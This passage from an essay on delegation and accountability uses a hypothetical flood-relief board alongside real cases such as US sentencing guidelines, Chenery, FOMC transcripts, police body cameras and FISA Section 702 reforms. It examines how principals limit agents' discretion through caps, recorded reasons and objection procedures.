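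The principal also has to keep its word. When a home needs £20,000, the assembly and the board would both like to break the £18,000 ceiling, but if the assembly gives in, the board will soon claim that every home needs £20,000. If the assembly instead keeps the final decision and treats the board's figures as advice, the board exaggerates them, the assembly discounts them, and much of the information is lost. The formulas in *Designing Public Information* give a loss of about 0.031 at best when b = 0.1, roughly three times the loss from letting the board decide without limits.

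A ceiling can vary without inviting this kind of pleading if it depends on facts that the agent does not control. *Designing Public Information* gives the example of a fiscal rule that caps a spending agency's budget according to an official forecast. The cap matters most in a boom, when the agency's wishes and the treasury's are furthest apart.

### When a plain ceiling is the wrong limit

These results assume that every value of θ is equally likely. When cases instead fall into distinct kinds, a fixed schedule of payments can beat a ceiling. *Random Cap* (Jia 2026) gives an example in which θ has only two possible values. In an Eastmere version, half the homes need £8,000, half need £18,000, and the board again wants to overpay by £2,000. If the assembly allows only those two sums, the board pays every home the right amount. It would like to spend £10,000 on the less damaged homes, but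 £8,000 is closer to that than £18,000. Under the best ceiling, £18,000, it overpays the less damaged half by £2,000 each.

A new board may have no idea how common each level of damage will be. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges limits by their worst-case performance. On that test, no fixed limit beats full discretion when b is 0.5 or less, and none beats a single fixed action when b is larger. A principal can improve on both by drawing some of the limits at random. In the best arrangement, the agent may always take a default action but never one just above it. This gap stops the agent from creeping upwards in ordinary cases. The agent may also be allowed a range of actions above the gap, with a floor and ceiling drawn at random.

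According to their formula, the lottery cuts the worst-case loss by a third at b = 0.5 but by only about 0.01% at b = 0.1, so a principal with a loyal agent can ignore it. It also fits poorly with Fuller's reasons for wanting rules, because people who know a lottery's terms still cannot plan around its result. The default and the gap are easier to use. The researchers compare them to a dean's practice of letting a department make a standard salary offer and approving a much higher one only for an exceptional candidate.

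All these models assume that the agent already knows the facts. If it has to work to find them out, Ball and Gao show that the principal may gain by banning actions in the middle of the range. A board that has not inspected a home will want to pay about £12,000, which is the average need of £10,000 plus its usual £2,000. If the assembly forbids sums close to £12,000, the board can no longer pay its best guess, so it has more reason to inspect. The drawback is that the board cannot pay £12,000 even when an inspection shows that amount to be sensible.

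### Permitted, with paperwork

A principal can also allow an action but make it tedious. In Ambrus and Egorov's *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (2009), the principal decides how much paperwork goes with each action. The paperwork is pure waste in the model, and the principal indirectly pays for it, because the agent will not take the job unless the wage compensates for it.

Whether the paperwork is worthwhile depends on how much the decision matters to each side. If it matters no more to the principal than to the agent, the paperwork is too great a burden and a ceiling is better. If it matters twice as much to the principal and b is 0.1, the agent should be free to choose anything up to 0.9, and any action y above that should require paperwork that imposes a burden of (y − 0.9)² on the agent. When θ is 1, the agent would like to choose 1.1 but chooses 1, the principal's ideal, with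 a paperwork burden of 0.01. When θ is 0.9, it chooses 0.95, halfway between what it wants and what the principal wants. The flood-relief board might pay up to £18,000 on one signature and require a surveyor's report and further approvals for anything more.

Burdens of this kind can change who makes the decision. McCubbins describes how the US Consumer Product Safety Commission originally had to contract with outsiders to write its safety rules. The drafting would have cost more than the commission's budget for the whole process, so the work went to groups willing to pay for it themselves.

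### Judges under a sentencing grid

Federal sentencing in the US is an unusually good test of what happens when a principal restricts its agents' discretion and later loosens the restrictions. Until the late 1980s a federal judge could usually impose any sentence up to the statutory maximum. Congress wanted similar offenders to receive similar sentences, and in 1984 it set up a commission to write guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. The judge looked up the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record on a grid, which gave a range of months. For most prison terms, the top of the range could exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever was greater. A judge who went outside the range had to give reasons.

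James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith measured the guidelines' effect in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999). They compared judges with similar caseloads, so a lasting gap between two judges' average sentences probably reflected differences between the judges rather than the defendants. The expected gap between two typical judges fell from about 17 per cent (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to about 11 per cent (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The guidelines seem to have removed roughly a third of the proportional gap, but less of the gap in months because sentences had become longer. Averages also hide some differences, since two judges can have the same average if one is harsh on fraud and the other on drugs.

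In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they required judges to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The guidelines became advisory. Crystal Yang studied almost 400,000 defendants in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014) and found that the disparity between judges had doubled since the change. Judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than judges who had worked under the mandatory system. The two studies used different data and methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that binding rules made a defendant's sentence depend less on which judge heard the case.

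The grid did not bind prosecutors, who help decide which part of it applies by choosing the charges. They can also bring charges with a mandatory minimum sentence, which limits the judge whatever the guidelines recommend. Yang found that charging was a prominent source of disparity and that prosecutors seemed to use mandatory minimums selectively, depending on the judge. In *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (2014), Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr followed cases from arrest to sentence and found that Black defendants received sentences almost 10 per cent longer than those of comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial charges explained most of the difference.

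Cody Tuttle's *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (2019) comes closest to showing officials adapt their use of discretion to a rule. In 2010 Congress raised the amount of crack cocaine that triggers a ten-year minimum sentence from 50 grams to 280. The share of cases recorded at or just above 280 grams then jumped, and it rose most for Black and Hispanic defendants. Dealers had no reason to start carrying 280 grams, and Tuttle traced the jump to the discretion of a minority of prosecutors.

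The flood-relief board's 30-centimetre rule has the same weakness. It would take discretion away from the board but give some of it to the inspector who measures the water, so the assembly should expect a surprising number of homes to be recorded as having 31 centimetres.

### The intelligible principle

The sentencing commission also raised the question of whether Congress could delegate such a task. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine holds that Congress may not give that power away. Since *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court has allowed a delegation if Congress lays down an "intelligible principle" for the agent to follow. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Court held that the goals and factors Congress had given the commission met that test.

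Nearly all statutes survive challenges under the nondelegation doctrine. The US Supreme Court has used it to strike down only two provisions, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of oil produced in breach of state quotas but gave no guidance on when to do so. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries. In 2001, the Court upheld an instruction to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health".

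Critics of the modern administrative state have long wanted a stricter test. McCubbins traces their position to the Jeffersonians, who thought a broad statute in effect let officials make the law. He argues that the remedy lies in the political controls Congress already has over its agencies. Supporters of a stricter test came close to a majority in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), where three justices dissented and a fourth said he was willing to reconsider the doctrine.

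Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, decides how much they pay. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the challengers argued that the payments were a tax and that Congress had to set a rate or a numerical ceiling. The Supreme Court rejected their argument by six votes to three. Justice Kagan's majority opinion read the statute's requirement of "sufficient" funding as both a minimum and a maximum, so the regulator may raise what the subsidies need and no more. Kagan also pointed out that Congress could satisfy a demand for a number by choosing an absurdly high one.

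That is a fair reply, but a sensible numerical limit is easier to check than the word "sufficient". Anyone can see when an agency has exceeded the limit, but a court has to decide what is sufficient, and courts differ in how freely they let agencies interpret their own mandates.

In February 2026 the Court decided another large dispute over delegated power, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, again by six to three, that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The decision depended on what Congress had delegated, not on whether Congress could have delegated it, so it did not tighten the doctrine. The intelligible principle therefore remains a very loose limit on how vague an American mandate may be, and a principal that wants a tight mandate has to write one.

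### Whether form hinders a wicked ruler

Fuller called his eight requirements the "inner morality" of law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought they were only rules for doing a job efficiently and, as Harmon recounts, remarked that a poisoner could have such rules too. If Hart was right, an agent with bad aims could meet every requirement and pursue those aims more effectively as a result.

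Two Cambridge philosophers, Matthew Kramer and Nigel Simmonds, continued this argument. Kramer holds that wicked rulers have selfish reasons to govern through clear, public and reliable rules. People cannot obey orders they have not heard of, and they have little reason to obey if the police are just as likely to arrest them when they do. Thousands of officials also need common rules to work together. Kramer therefore thinks we cannot infer anything about a ruler's morals from their respect for the rule of law.

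Simmonds replies that these reasons no longer hold when the ruler faces opposition. A regime that punishes only breaches of published rules cannot punish a critic who is careful to break none. It also loses the fear that uncertainty creates, which keeps people well away from anything the regime might dislike. And rules always leave people some room, however small, to act without an official's permission. On this view, a ruler who cares only about staying in power has good reason to break Fuller's requirements, and one who follows them faithfully must care about something else.

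South Africa under apartheid gives each of them some support. The pass laws, which controlled where Black people could live and work, were public, detailed and cruel, and the state enforced them for decades. Against its organised opponents, the state used the Terrorism Act of 1967, which allowed the police to hold people indefinitely without trial and applied retroactively to acts committed since June 1962. The government kept to legal form while managing a workforce and dropped much of it when it felt threatened. Legal form did obstruct the government, as Simmonds would expect, but the government controlled the legislature and could remove the obstacle by passing new laws.

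Rundle (2022), in *Revisiting the Rule of Law*, describes a related distinction between the rule of law, under which rulers and ruled must both obey the law, and rule by law, under which the ruler uses law as a tool. Some philosophers see these as points on a scale, because even a ruler who uses law only as a tool must meet the requirements that make it law. But a ruler can meet those requirements while removing everything that might enforce them later.

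Kim Lane Scheppele calls this *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), and her leading example is Hungary. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. Fidesz changed how parliament nominated constitutional judges, enlarged the constitutional court and then passed a new constitution. It also cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed roughly a tenth of them. That rule was general, public and clear, applying to every judge of the relevant age. Scheppele also points out that a government can borrow each of its institutions from some respectable democracy and still combine them into a system that no longer restrains it.

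Fuller's requirements are therefore most useful against an agent that cannot rewrite the rules about who checks it. The assembly can prevent the flood-relief board from doing so by keeping control of the board's membership, complaints procedure and audits. Hungary's parliament had no principal above it except the voters, although the country had accepted the authority of the European Union's court. That court ruled in November 2012 that the sudden cut in the judges' retirement age was unlawful age discrimination, but by then the government had filled many of the vacant posts.

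## Recording decisions and the reasons for them

A published rule restrains the flood-relief board only if somebody can compare the rule with what the board did. A record of each decision makes that comparison possible. If the board must also record its reasons, the record can expose an improper purpose that the decision alone would not reveal.

### What a useful record holds

Suppose the board awards £9,000 to a household in Mill Lane. A useful record of the decision has five entries.

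| Entry | Mill Lane | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Three named members, with the chair absent | Whether they were entitled to decide, and whether any of them had a stake |
| Which power | The power to award grants to households in Eastmere | Whether the power exists and covers this household |
| What evidence | An inspector's report of 42 centimetres of water and two builders' quotations | Whether the facts are true, and whether the members had them at the time |
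| What reasons | The floor and wiring are unsafe, and the lower quotation is enough to fix them | Whether the reasons serve the board's purpose and match those in similar cases |
| Who dissented | One member would have paid £7,000 because the floor was already rotten | Which points the majority knew to be doubtful |

The Mill Lane entry may look perfect on its own. Favouritism is more likely to show when someone compares 200 entries and finds that the board accepted the lower quotation in some streets and the higher one in others. The entries therefore need dates and a common format.

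The board should record its reasons before it pays. By the time somebody complains, the members will have forgotten some of what they thought, and they will know which answer they need. A record made at the time can still be dishonest, as when the Westminster councillors' papers called likely Conservative voters "new residents". But it is harder to invent a convincing false reason before knowing what questions people will ask about it.

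### Why late reasons count for less

American law has a firm rule against defending an agency's decision with reasons supplied later. The rule comes from *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a utility holding company whose managers had bought some of its preferred shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the reorganisation, refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other holders. It said that principles already established by the courts required the refusal. The Court held that they did not. The SEC might have been able to justify the order on other grounds, but it had not done so, and the Court sent the case back.

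When the dispute returned in 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* stated the rule more fully. A court must judge an agency's decision "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency". If those grounds are bad, the court may not supply better ones, because it would then be making a choice that Congress left to the agency. The agency must also state its grounds clearly enough for a court to understand them. The wording need not be elegant, and in the first case the U.S. Supreme Court (1943) denied that it was enforcing formal requirements.

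Courts are more lenient with Congress and lower courts. They uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never mentioned, and an appeal court can affirm a judgment even if the lower court's reasoning was faulty. In *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, the law professor Kevin Stack argues that distrust of agencies' lawyers only partly explains the difference. He also connects the rule to the nondelegation doctrine. In his view, if Congress may delegate power only with a principle to guide it, the agency should have to show that it was following that principle when it acted.

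The *Chenery* rule matters most when an agent uses a real power for the wrong purpose. If the board could supply its reasons later, its lawyers would need to find only one respectable reason for starting with the streets whose residents vote for the ruling party. Under the rule, the board has to state its reason when it decides. If it writes "worst damage first", anyone can check that reason against the inspectors' measurements.

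A court can also use the rest of the record to test whether the stated reason was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal papers showed he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court held the explanation was contrived, and the census went ahead without the question.

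But an agency that loses under *Chenery* may try again. As the U.S. Supreme Court put it in 1947, the SEC "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time it won. Their earlier win had brought the managers a four-year delay and a better explanation. The rule can therefore force an agent to give a reason it is willing to defend, but it cannot ensure a different decision.

### When watching makes an agent conform

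Recording more does not always help the principal. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, analyses an expert who wants to look competent. The principal always sees the result of the expert's action and chooses whether to see the action too.

An Eastmere version of Prat's example shows how seeing the action can do harm. The board hires a surveyor to decide, house by house, whether to underpin the foundations. Half the houses need it. The surveyor is equally likely to be good or bad, and nobody, including the surveyor, knows which. A good surveyor always recognises weak foundations but guesses when they are sound, while a bad surveyor guesses every time.

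Suppose the board learns only whether each decision was right. A right decision raises its estimate of the chance that the surveyor is good from 50 to 60 per cent, and a wrong one lowers it. The surveyor therefore tries to be right by following their own judgement, which is correct for three-quarters of the weak houses and half of the sound ones, or five-eighths of all houses.

Suppose the board also sees what the surveyor did. If it expects surveyors to follow their judgement, it will estimate the chance that this surveyor is good as follows.

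| | Foundations were weak | Foundations were sound |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyor underpins | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Surveyor leaves them alone | 0 | 1/2 |

Underpinning never looks worse than leaving the foundations alone, and it looks much better if they turn out to be weak. Surveyors therefore end up underpinning every house, even those they think are sound. This decision is right only half the time, and the board learns nothing about which surveyors are good.

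This happens because a judgement of "weak" is much better evidence of skill than a judgement of "sound". If a good surveyor could also recognise sound foundations at least three-quarters of the time, surveyors could be honest without harming their own interests, even when watched. The board would then gain by watching, because it would get the same decisions and learn more about the surveyor.

A promise not to look is hard to keep, because once the surveyor has acted, the board always gains by looking. It gains most in the cases where expecting to be watched would have done the most damage. Prat's more practical suggestion is that a principal should avoid revealing actions before their results, because an expert who bluffs has less to fear if nobody can yet see how the decision turned out. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, does not give citizens a right to information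 about a public decision until the government has implemented it.

Even seeing results can harm the principal when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. *Costly transparency* shows that an expert whose results are visible may choose the option most likely to be right, although the principal would prefer caution. For example, a board may want a house underpinned although it is probably sound, because it would collapse if it were not.

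The expert in Prat's model has no mandate to exceed, so the model is of limited use to a principal trying to keep agents within one. A surveyor who underpins a house in the next valley exceeds the mandate even if the result is excellent, and the assembly can discover this only by seeing the action. The assembly should therefore always be able to see who received what and under which power. The case for privacy is stronger for the discussion before a decision, when members are still working out what they think.

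### The Federal Reserve's tapes

The committee that sets US interest rates provides unusually good evidence on what happens when such discussions become public. It has 19 members, of whom 12 vote at a time. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Greenspan had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

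The FOMC transcripts contain much more disagreement than the votes. In *The FOMC*, Ellen Meade found that members officially dissented 7.5 per cent of the time under Greenspan but disagreed in about 30 per cent of the discussions of the short-term interest rate. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), she and David Stasavage tested whether publishing the transcripts affected how often members disagreed. They coded what each member said about Greenspan's proposals between 1989 and 1997, and found that members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions. They found no effect on votes, as would be expected, because votes had always been public.

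*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), a later study with more data, examined 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before 1993, the members based in Washington, called governors, disagreed with the chair 29 per cent of the time. Once members knew that the public would read their words, the rate of disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among the governors but only about 4 points among the presidents of the regional banks.

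Less disagreement could mean that members were hiding their views or that they were arriving better prepared. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both effects by comparing how the 19 members serving in late 1993 spoke in the four years before the change and the four years after. The meetings became more like a series of prepared speeches. In the discussion of what to do about interest rates, the average member used 30 per cent more words and cited 45 per cent more numbers, but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions.

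The economy and the style of economic debate also changed in those years, so Hansen and his colleagues compared newer members with those who had about 20 more years' experience at the Federal Reserve. Newer members have more to prove, so publication should affect them more. In the opening discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, newcomers' use of numbers rose by 48 per cent relative to the change among veterans, and they raised a wider range of topics. In the less scripted policy discussion that followed, they made 34 per cent fewer statements and asked 52 per cent fewer questions, again relative to the change among veterans, and kept to a narrower range of topics. They also became less likely to dissent, although this result depends on a score that the researchers derived from the topics each member discussed. With Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, the difference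 between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

Newcomers nevertheless became more influential. After 1993, the topics they raised better predicted what other members, including Greenspan, would discuss later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. The newcomers' greater influence is reasonable evidence that colleagues found them worth listening to, but it does not show that the committee set better interest rates.

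Iaryczower and colleagues tried to answer that question with a model that estimates each member's skill, policy leanings and concern for reputation. They find that publication made correct recommendations more likely overall, improving decisions in recessions but worsening them in booms. The main reason is that members suppressed their own leanings to look competent and unbiased. If so, publication brought them closer to their mandate. The result depends on the model, however, because nobody can look up the correct interest rate. The researchers had to infer the right policy for each meeting from members' recommendations and economic forecasts.

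Members might also have moved their arguments to private conversations before the meeting. Greenspan visited the governors one by one to explain his views. He had less opportunity to meet the regional presidents, who work in other cities, and Hansen and colleagues found that their main results became stronger when they left the governors out. Private meetings therefore probably do not explain the whole change, but any body that publishes records of its formal meetings gives members a reason to talk privately.

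The Bank of England has a compromise that fits this evidence well. Its rate-setters debate freely on one day and read out prepared explanations on another. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the explanations after eight years, but it keeps the debate private.

The Federal Reserve is reconsidering its own policy. Kevin Warsh, who took over as chair in 2026, wants members to argue more fiercely and thinks that recording meetings discourages this, according to Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026). American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'* reported in June that Warsh was setting up task forces to review the Fed's practices, including its minutes and transcripts, and expected their recommendations by the end of the year. Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, instead wants the Fed to publish transcripts and staff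 forecasts sooner, which he argues would make the committee more accountable, according to Koroes's *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (2026).

### Cameras that officers control

Police body cameras record actions rather than deliberation, and many reformers expected officers to show more restraint if they knew that someone might watch the video. *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2019), by David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock, tested this in Washington, DC. The researchers chose by lottery which of 2,224 officers would wear cameras and followed the officers for at least seven months. The cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force, complaints from the public and the outcomes of court cases.

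Officers without cameras often answered calls alongside officers who had them, so both groups may have behaved as if on film, which would hide some of the effect. Washington's police had also spent years under federal supervision of their use of force, so they may have had less room to improve than other departments. The trial is still strong evidence that handing out cameras in a city like Washington would not produce a large change.

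In a 2016 analysis of ten randomised trials, Barak Ariel and colleagues offer another explanation for disappointing results, which is that some officers chose for themselves when to record. The trials randomly assigned cameras to shifts rather than to officers. During camera shifts, officers were supposed to record every encounter and tell people they were being recorded. Overall, the cameras had no clear effect on the use of force. But where officers followed the instructions, force was 37 per cent lower on camera shifts than on shifts without cameras. Where they chose when to record, it was 71 per cent higher.

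Those two figures deserve less trust than the overall result. The lottery assigned cameras to shifts, but officers' compliance with the instructions was not randomized, and a force whose officers obey instructions about cameras may also be better at controlling violence. Officers who switch a camera on only when an encounter becomes hostile may make it worse, or they may be recording encounters that were already going badly. Even so, a principal has good reason not to let the agent control the camera. If an officer can choose when to record, the principal can infer very little from the absence of a video, and the existing videos are a biased sample.

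### Writing a reason before opening the file

A principal can also make an agent write down a reason before using a power. The FBI now has to do this for some searches of communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. The agencies inevitably collect some Americans' messages too, and FBI staff can look for these by searching for a person's name, phone number or email address. After the court that supervises the programme found repeated improper searches, the FBI required staff to write a case-specific justification before opening anything that a search for an American had returned, as part of reforms that began in 2021.

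The US intelligence agencies publish the number of different search terms relating to Americans that the FBI used in each twelve-month period.

| Year to November | Search terms relating to Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

The fall is enormous, but written reasons don't account for all of it. More than half of the 2021 total came from an investigation into foreign hackers, in which the FBI ran huge batches of searches for possible victims. At about the same time, the FBI changed its software so that searches no longer included Section 702 data by default and users had to ask for it. Large batches also began to need a lawyer's approval. These changes would have cut the count sharply even without written justifications.

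The share of searches that met the legal standard is more informative than the number of searches. The FBI's internal auditors put that share at 82 per cent before the reforms and 96 per cent afterwards. Because the reforms were introduced together, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of requiring written reasons, though a written reason does give an auditor something to check.

The counts also depend on what the software logs as a search. In 2024 the Justice Department learned of a filter in one FBI system that let staff pick out a particular American's communications without logging a search. The published figure for that year is therefore probably too low, and staff could run the unlogged searches without giving the required reason.

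In April 2024 Congress wrote into law the duty of FBI staff to record the facts that justify a search for an American. In most cases a supervisor or lawyer must also approve the search beforehand. The same act extended Section 702 only until April 2026, so the statutory duty will lapse then unless Congress renews the programme.

### When the record is missing

An agent who keeps no record of a decision often benefits, because anyone challenging the decision has no record to cite. A dispute over the European Commission's vaccine purchases shows how a court can reduce that advantage. In 2021, while the Commission was negotiating for up to 1.8 billion doses of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, exchanged text messages with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla. Matina Stevi, a *New York Times* journalist, requested the messages under the EU's law on access to documents.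 The Commission replied that it did not hold any.

EU courts normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it says a document does not exist. *Stevi and The New York Times v Commission*, decided by the EU's General Court in May 2025, concerned text messages between Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla. The Court held that the applicants had rebutted the presumption, partly with interviews in which the two had discussed their contact. The Commission therefore had to explain credibly why it could not find the messages. It had not said clearly where it had searched, whether someone had deleted the messages, or whether von der Leyen had changed phones, so the Court annulled its refusal to release them. The Court made no finding that the vaccine purchase itself was improper.

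The Commission did not appeal, but Stevi did not get the messages. In a new reply that summer, the Commission said that the president's chief of staff had read them in 2021 and decided they were not important enough to register. It also said that they no longer existed. So the office whose conduct was in question had decided what should be recorded.

A principal can set a tougher default. The assembly could provide that a grant without a complete entry is unauthorised, or that a tribunal will presume any message a board member deletes would have counted against that member. Either rule would sometimes punish an honest mistake. If an unrecorded grant is invalid, a family whose home flooded might have to repay money because a clerk forgot a form. It would be fairer to make the board members answer for the omission.

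### Keeping the record out of the agent's hands

The agent should not be able to switch the record off. In Eastmere, the simplest precaution is to make the use of a power depend on recording it, so that the bank releases a grant only when it receives a completed entry. This works for payments and database searches, which have to pass through a system that someone else can control. It works less well for conversations, because a board member can phone a builder without making an entry.

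The agent also should not be able to edit the record afterwards. After 1993 the Federal Reserve began lightly editing speakers' words to make the transcripts easier to follow. The edits were probably innocent, but Hansen and colleagues point out that they may have removed small interjections, which made it harder to tell how the debate had changed. The assembly can avoid this problem by employing the clerk itself, keeping a copy that the board cannot reach, and requiring corrections to appear as new entries beside the old ones. The logs and written reasoning of AI models need similar protection.

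Finally, the record has to be short enough for people to read. A household that wants to object will read the entry about its own grant, and an auditor can read a sample of the rest, but neither will make much use of 300 hours of video from the board's meetings. Although short entries in a common format leave out a great deal, one person could read all 200 in a day and notice that the board had accepted the higher quotation only on the chair's own street.

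## Objection by affected people, members and insiders

A household in Eastmere reads the flood-relief board's record of its application and finds that the inspector wrote down 14 centimetres of water instead of 41. Finding the mistake won't get the household a grant unless it can object and someone is required to respond.

### The steps of an objection

The board must give notice of what it proposes to do and leave time for a response. If someone entitled to object does so, the board must reply. If the reply is poor, the objector needs to be able to take the matter to the assembly or, failing that, to a court.

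Decisions about a particular person usually carry a right to a hearing. Creyke writes in *Procedural Fairness in Tribunals and Commissions of Inquiry* that, under Australian law, the decision-maker must at least notify the person, generally in writing, with enough detail for them to understand the case against them and what they could lose. The person must also have a reasonable time to reply and a chance to respond to any information that is "credible, relevant and significant". The decision-maker does not have to reveal how it is weighing the evidence. The board would therefore have to show the household the figure of 14 centimetres before refusing the grant, but would not have to show its draft decision. A statute can expressly exclude the right, and courts may also find that it does not apply when a decision is urgent, involves national security or affects the public at large.

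A general rule affects too many people for each to have a hearing, so American agencies use a procedure called notice and comment. Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, sets out the steps in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone interested, and issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Courts also require the agency to disclose the critical data behind its proposal, respond to material comments, and start again if the final rule is not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one. Without this last requirement, an agency could propose a harmless rule, collect comments and adopt a different one.

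People cannot object in time to a proposal they have not heard about, and governments have recently been giving less notice. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) describes an order of April 2025 in which President Trump told agencies to repeal certain regulations without public comment. The order relied on the Act's "good cause" exception, on the grounds that recent Supreme Court rulings had made the regulations plainly unlawful. The European Commission fast-tracked a set of legislative proposals in 2025. For some, it dropped its usual 12-week consultation, and it held targeted meetings attended mostly by interest organisations. Real emergencies justify shortcuts, but an agent that decides for itself what counts as an emergency can avoid objection whenever it likes.

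### What objectors know and risk

The people who might object to the board's decisions know different things, and speaking up costs them different amounts.

| Objector | What they know | What they risk |
|---|---|---|
| An affected person, such as a household refused a grant | The facts of their own case, but rarely the board's real reasons | Time, money and the goodwill of a board they may need again |
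| A dissenting member of the board | The evidence and arguments at the meeting, but perhaps not what colleagues agreed beforehand | Influence over colleagues, and reappointment |
| An insider, such as an inspector or a clerk | What staff did, including anything they left out of the record | Their job and perhaps their career |

The household can prove that the measurement is wrong. Only the inspector may know that the chair asked for a low figure.

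A dissenting member is well placed to tell the assembly what to examine, but may object only because they lost the vote. A principal can allow for this by letting a minority delay a decision but not block it. English councils do this through "call-in", which lets councillors refer a decision to a scrutiny committee before the council's executive carries it out. The committee can ask the executive to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

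### Fire alarms and police patrols

In the early 1980s many scholars thought Congress neglected its duty to oversee agencies, because it held few systematic inspections. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied that the critics were looking only for these inspections, or "police patrols", while Congress had sensibly chosen to rely on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from affected people. Inspectors spend much of their time on decisions that harmed nobody, and because they see only a sample, they miss many that did harm. Complaints point legislators to the harmful decisions. When a statute is vague, the concrete cases in complaints also show legislators which readings of it they cannot accept.

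Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) notes that responding to an alarm also attracts press coverage, while routine monitoring wins few votes. That explains why legislators prefer alarms, but it does not show that alarms keep agencies within their mandates, which also requires somebody to respond. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars know much more about the procedures for raising alarms than about why individual legislators decide to intervene. When an agent has several principals, each may leave the response to the others.

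### Warning the principal before a decision is fixed

Even a principal that responds may be too late. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, show why a legislature often cannot restore its original policy after an agency has departed from it. (Other scholars call the three of them McNollgast, hence Asimow's title.)

Suppose three parties run the region together and each can block any change to the flood-relief scheme. The first wants the average grant to be £8,000, the second £10,000 and the third £14,000, and they settle on £10,000. The board then pays £12,000. This is closer to what the third party wanted, so it blocks a return to £10,000. If the board instead pays £16,000, all three parties want a cut, but the third will not accept less than £12,000, which is as far below its preferred £14,000 as £16,000 is above it. In both cases the parties cannot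 get back to £10,000, even though everyone can see what the board did and no party has changed its preference.

The remedy is for politicians to hear objections before the agency replaces the old policy. Notice-and-comment requirements make an agency move slowly and in public, which gives groups time to alert politicians and politicians time to act. On this view, some of the government delay that people complain about helps the legislature that imposed it.

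McCubbins and colleagues also argue that a legislature can use procedure to "stack the deck" in favour of the groups it wants to help. An agency with little money for research depends on information from outsiders, which gives well-organised groups more influence. Poorly organised groups gain influence if the legislature gives the agency a research budget or pays those groups to take part. The agency should then tend to favour the intended groups even when legislators are not monitoring it.

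### Whether the intended groups get their way

Asimow doubts that ordinary notice and comment does this. It gives a law's opponents the same chance to comment as its supporters, so it tends to help whoever is best organised when the agency writes the rule. When an alarm reaches the legislature, its current members decide how to respond, and they may want something different from what the members who passed the law wanted. An alarm can therefore make an agent obey its present principal rather than its mandate.

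In 1989 Congress decided that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, would pay doctors according to a fee schedule instead of their customary charges, partly to move money from surgeons and other specialists towards primary care. The agency that ran Medicare published a draft schedule and invited comments. Steven Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) found that the agency was more responsive to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the new system was meant to benefit.

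The deck-stacking theory predicts the opposite. The doctors facing cuts may have had better arguments, and Balla cautions that Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways. But the result suggests that an open invitation to object favours people with something to lose, whether or not the principal intended this.

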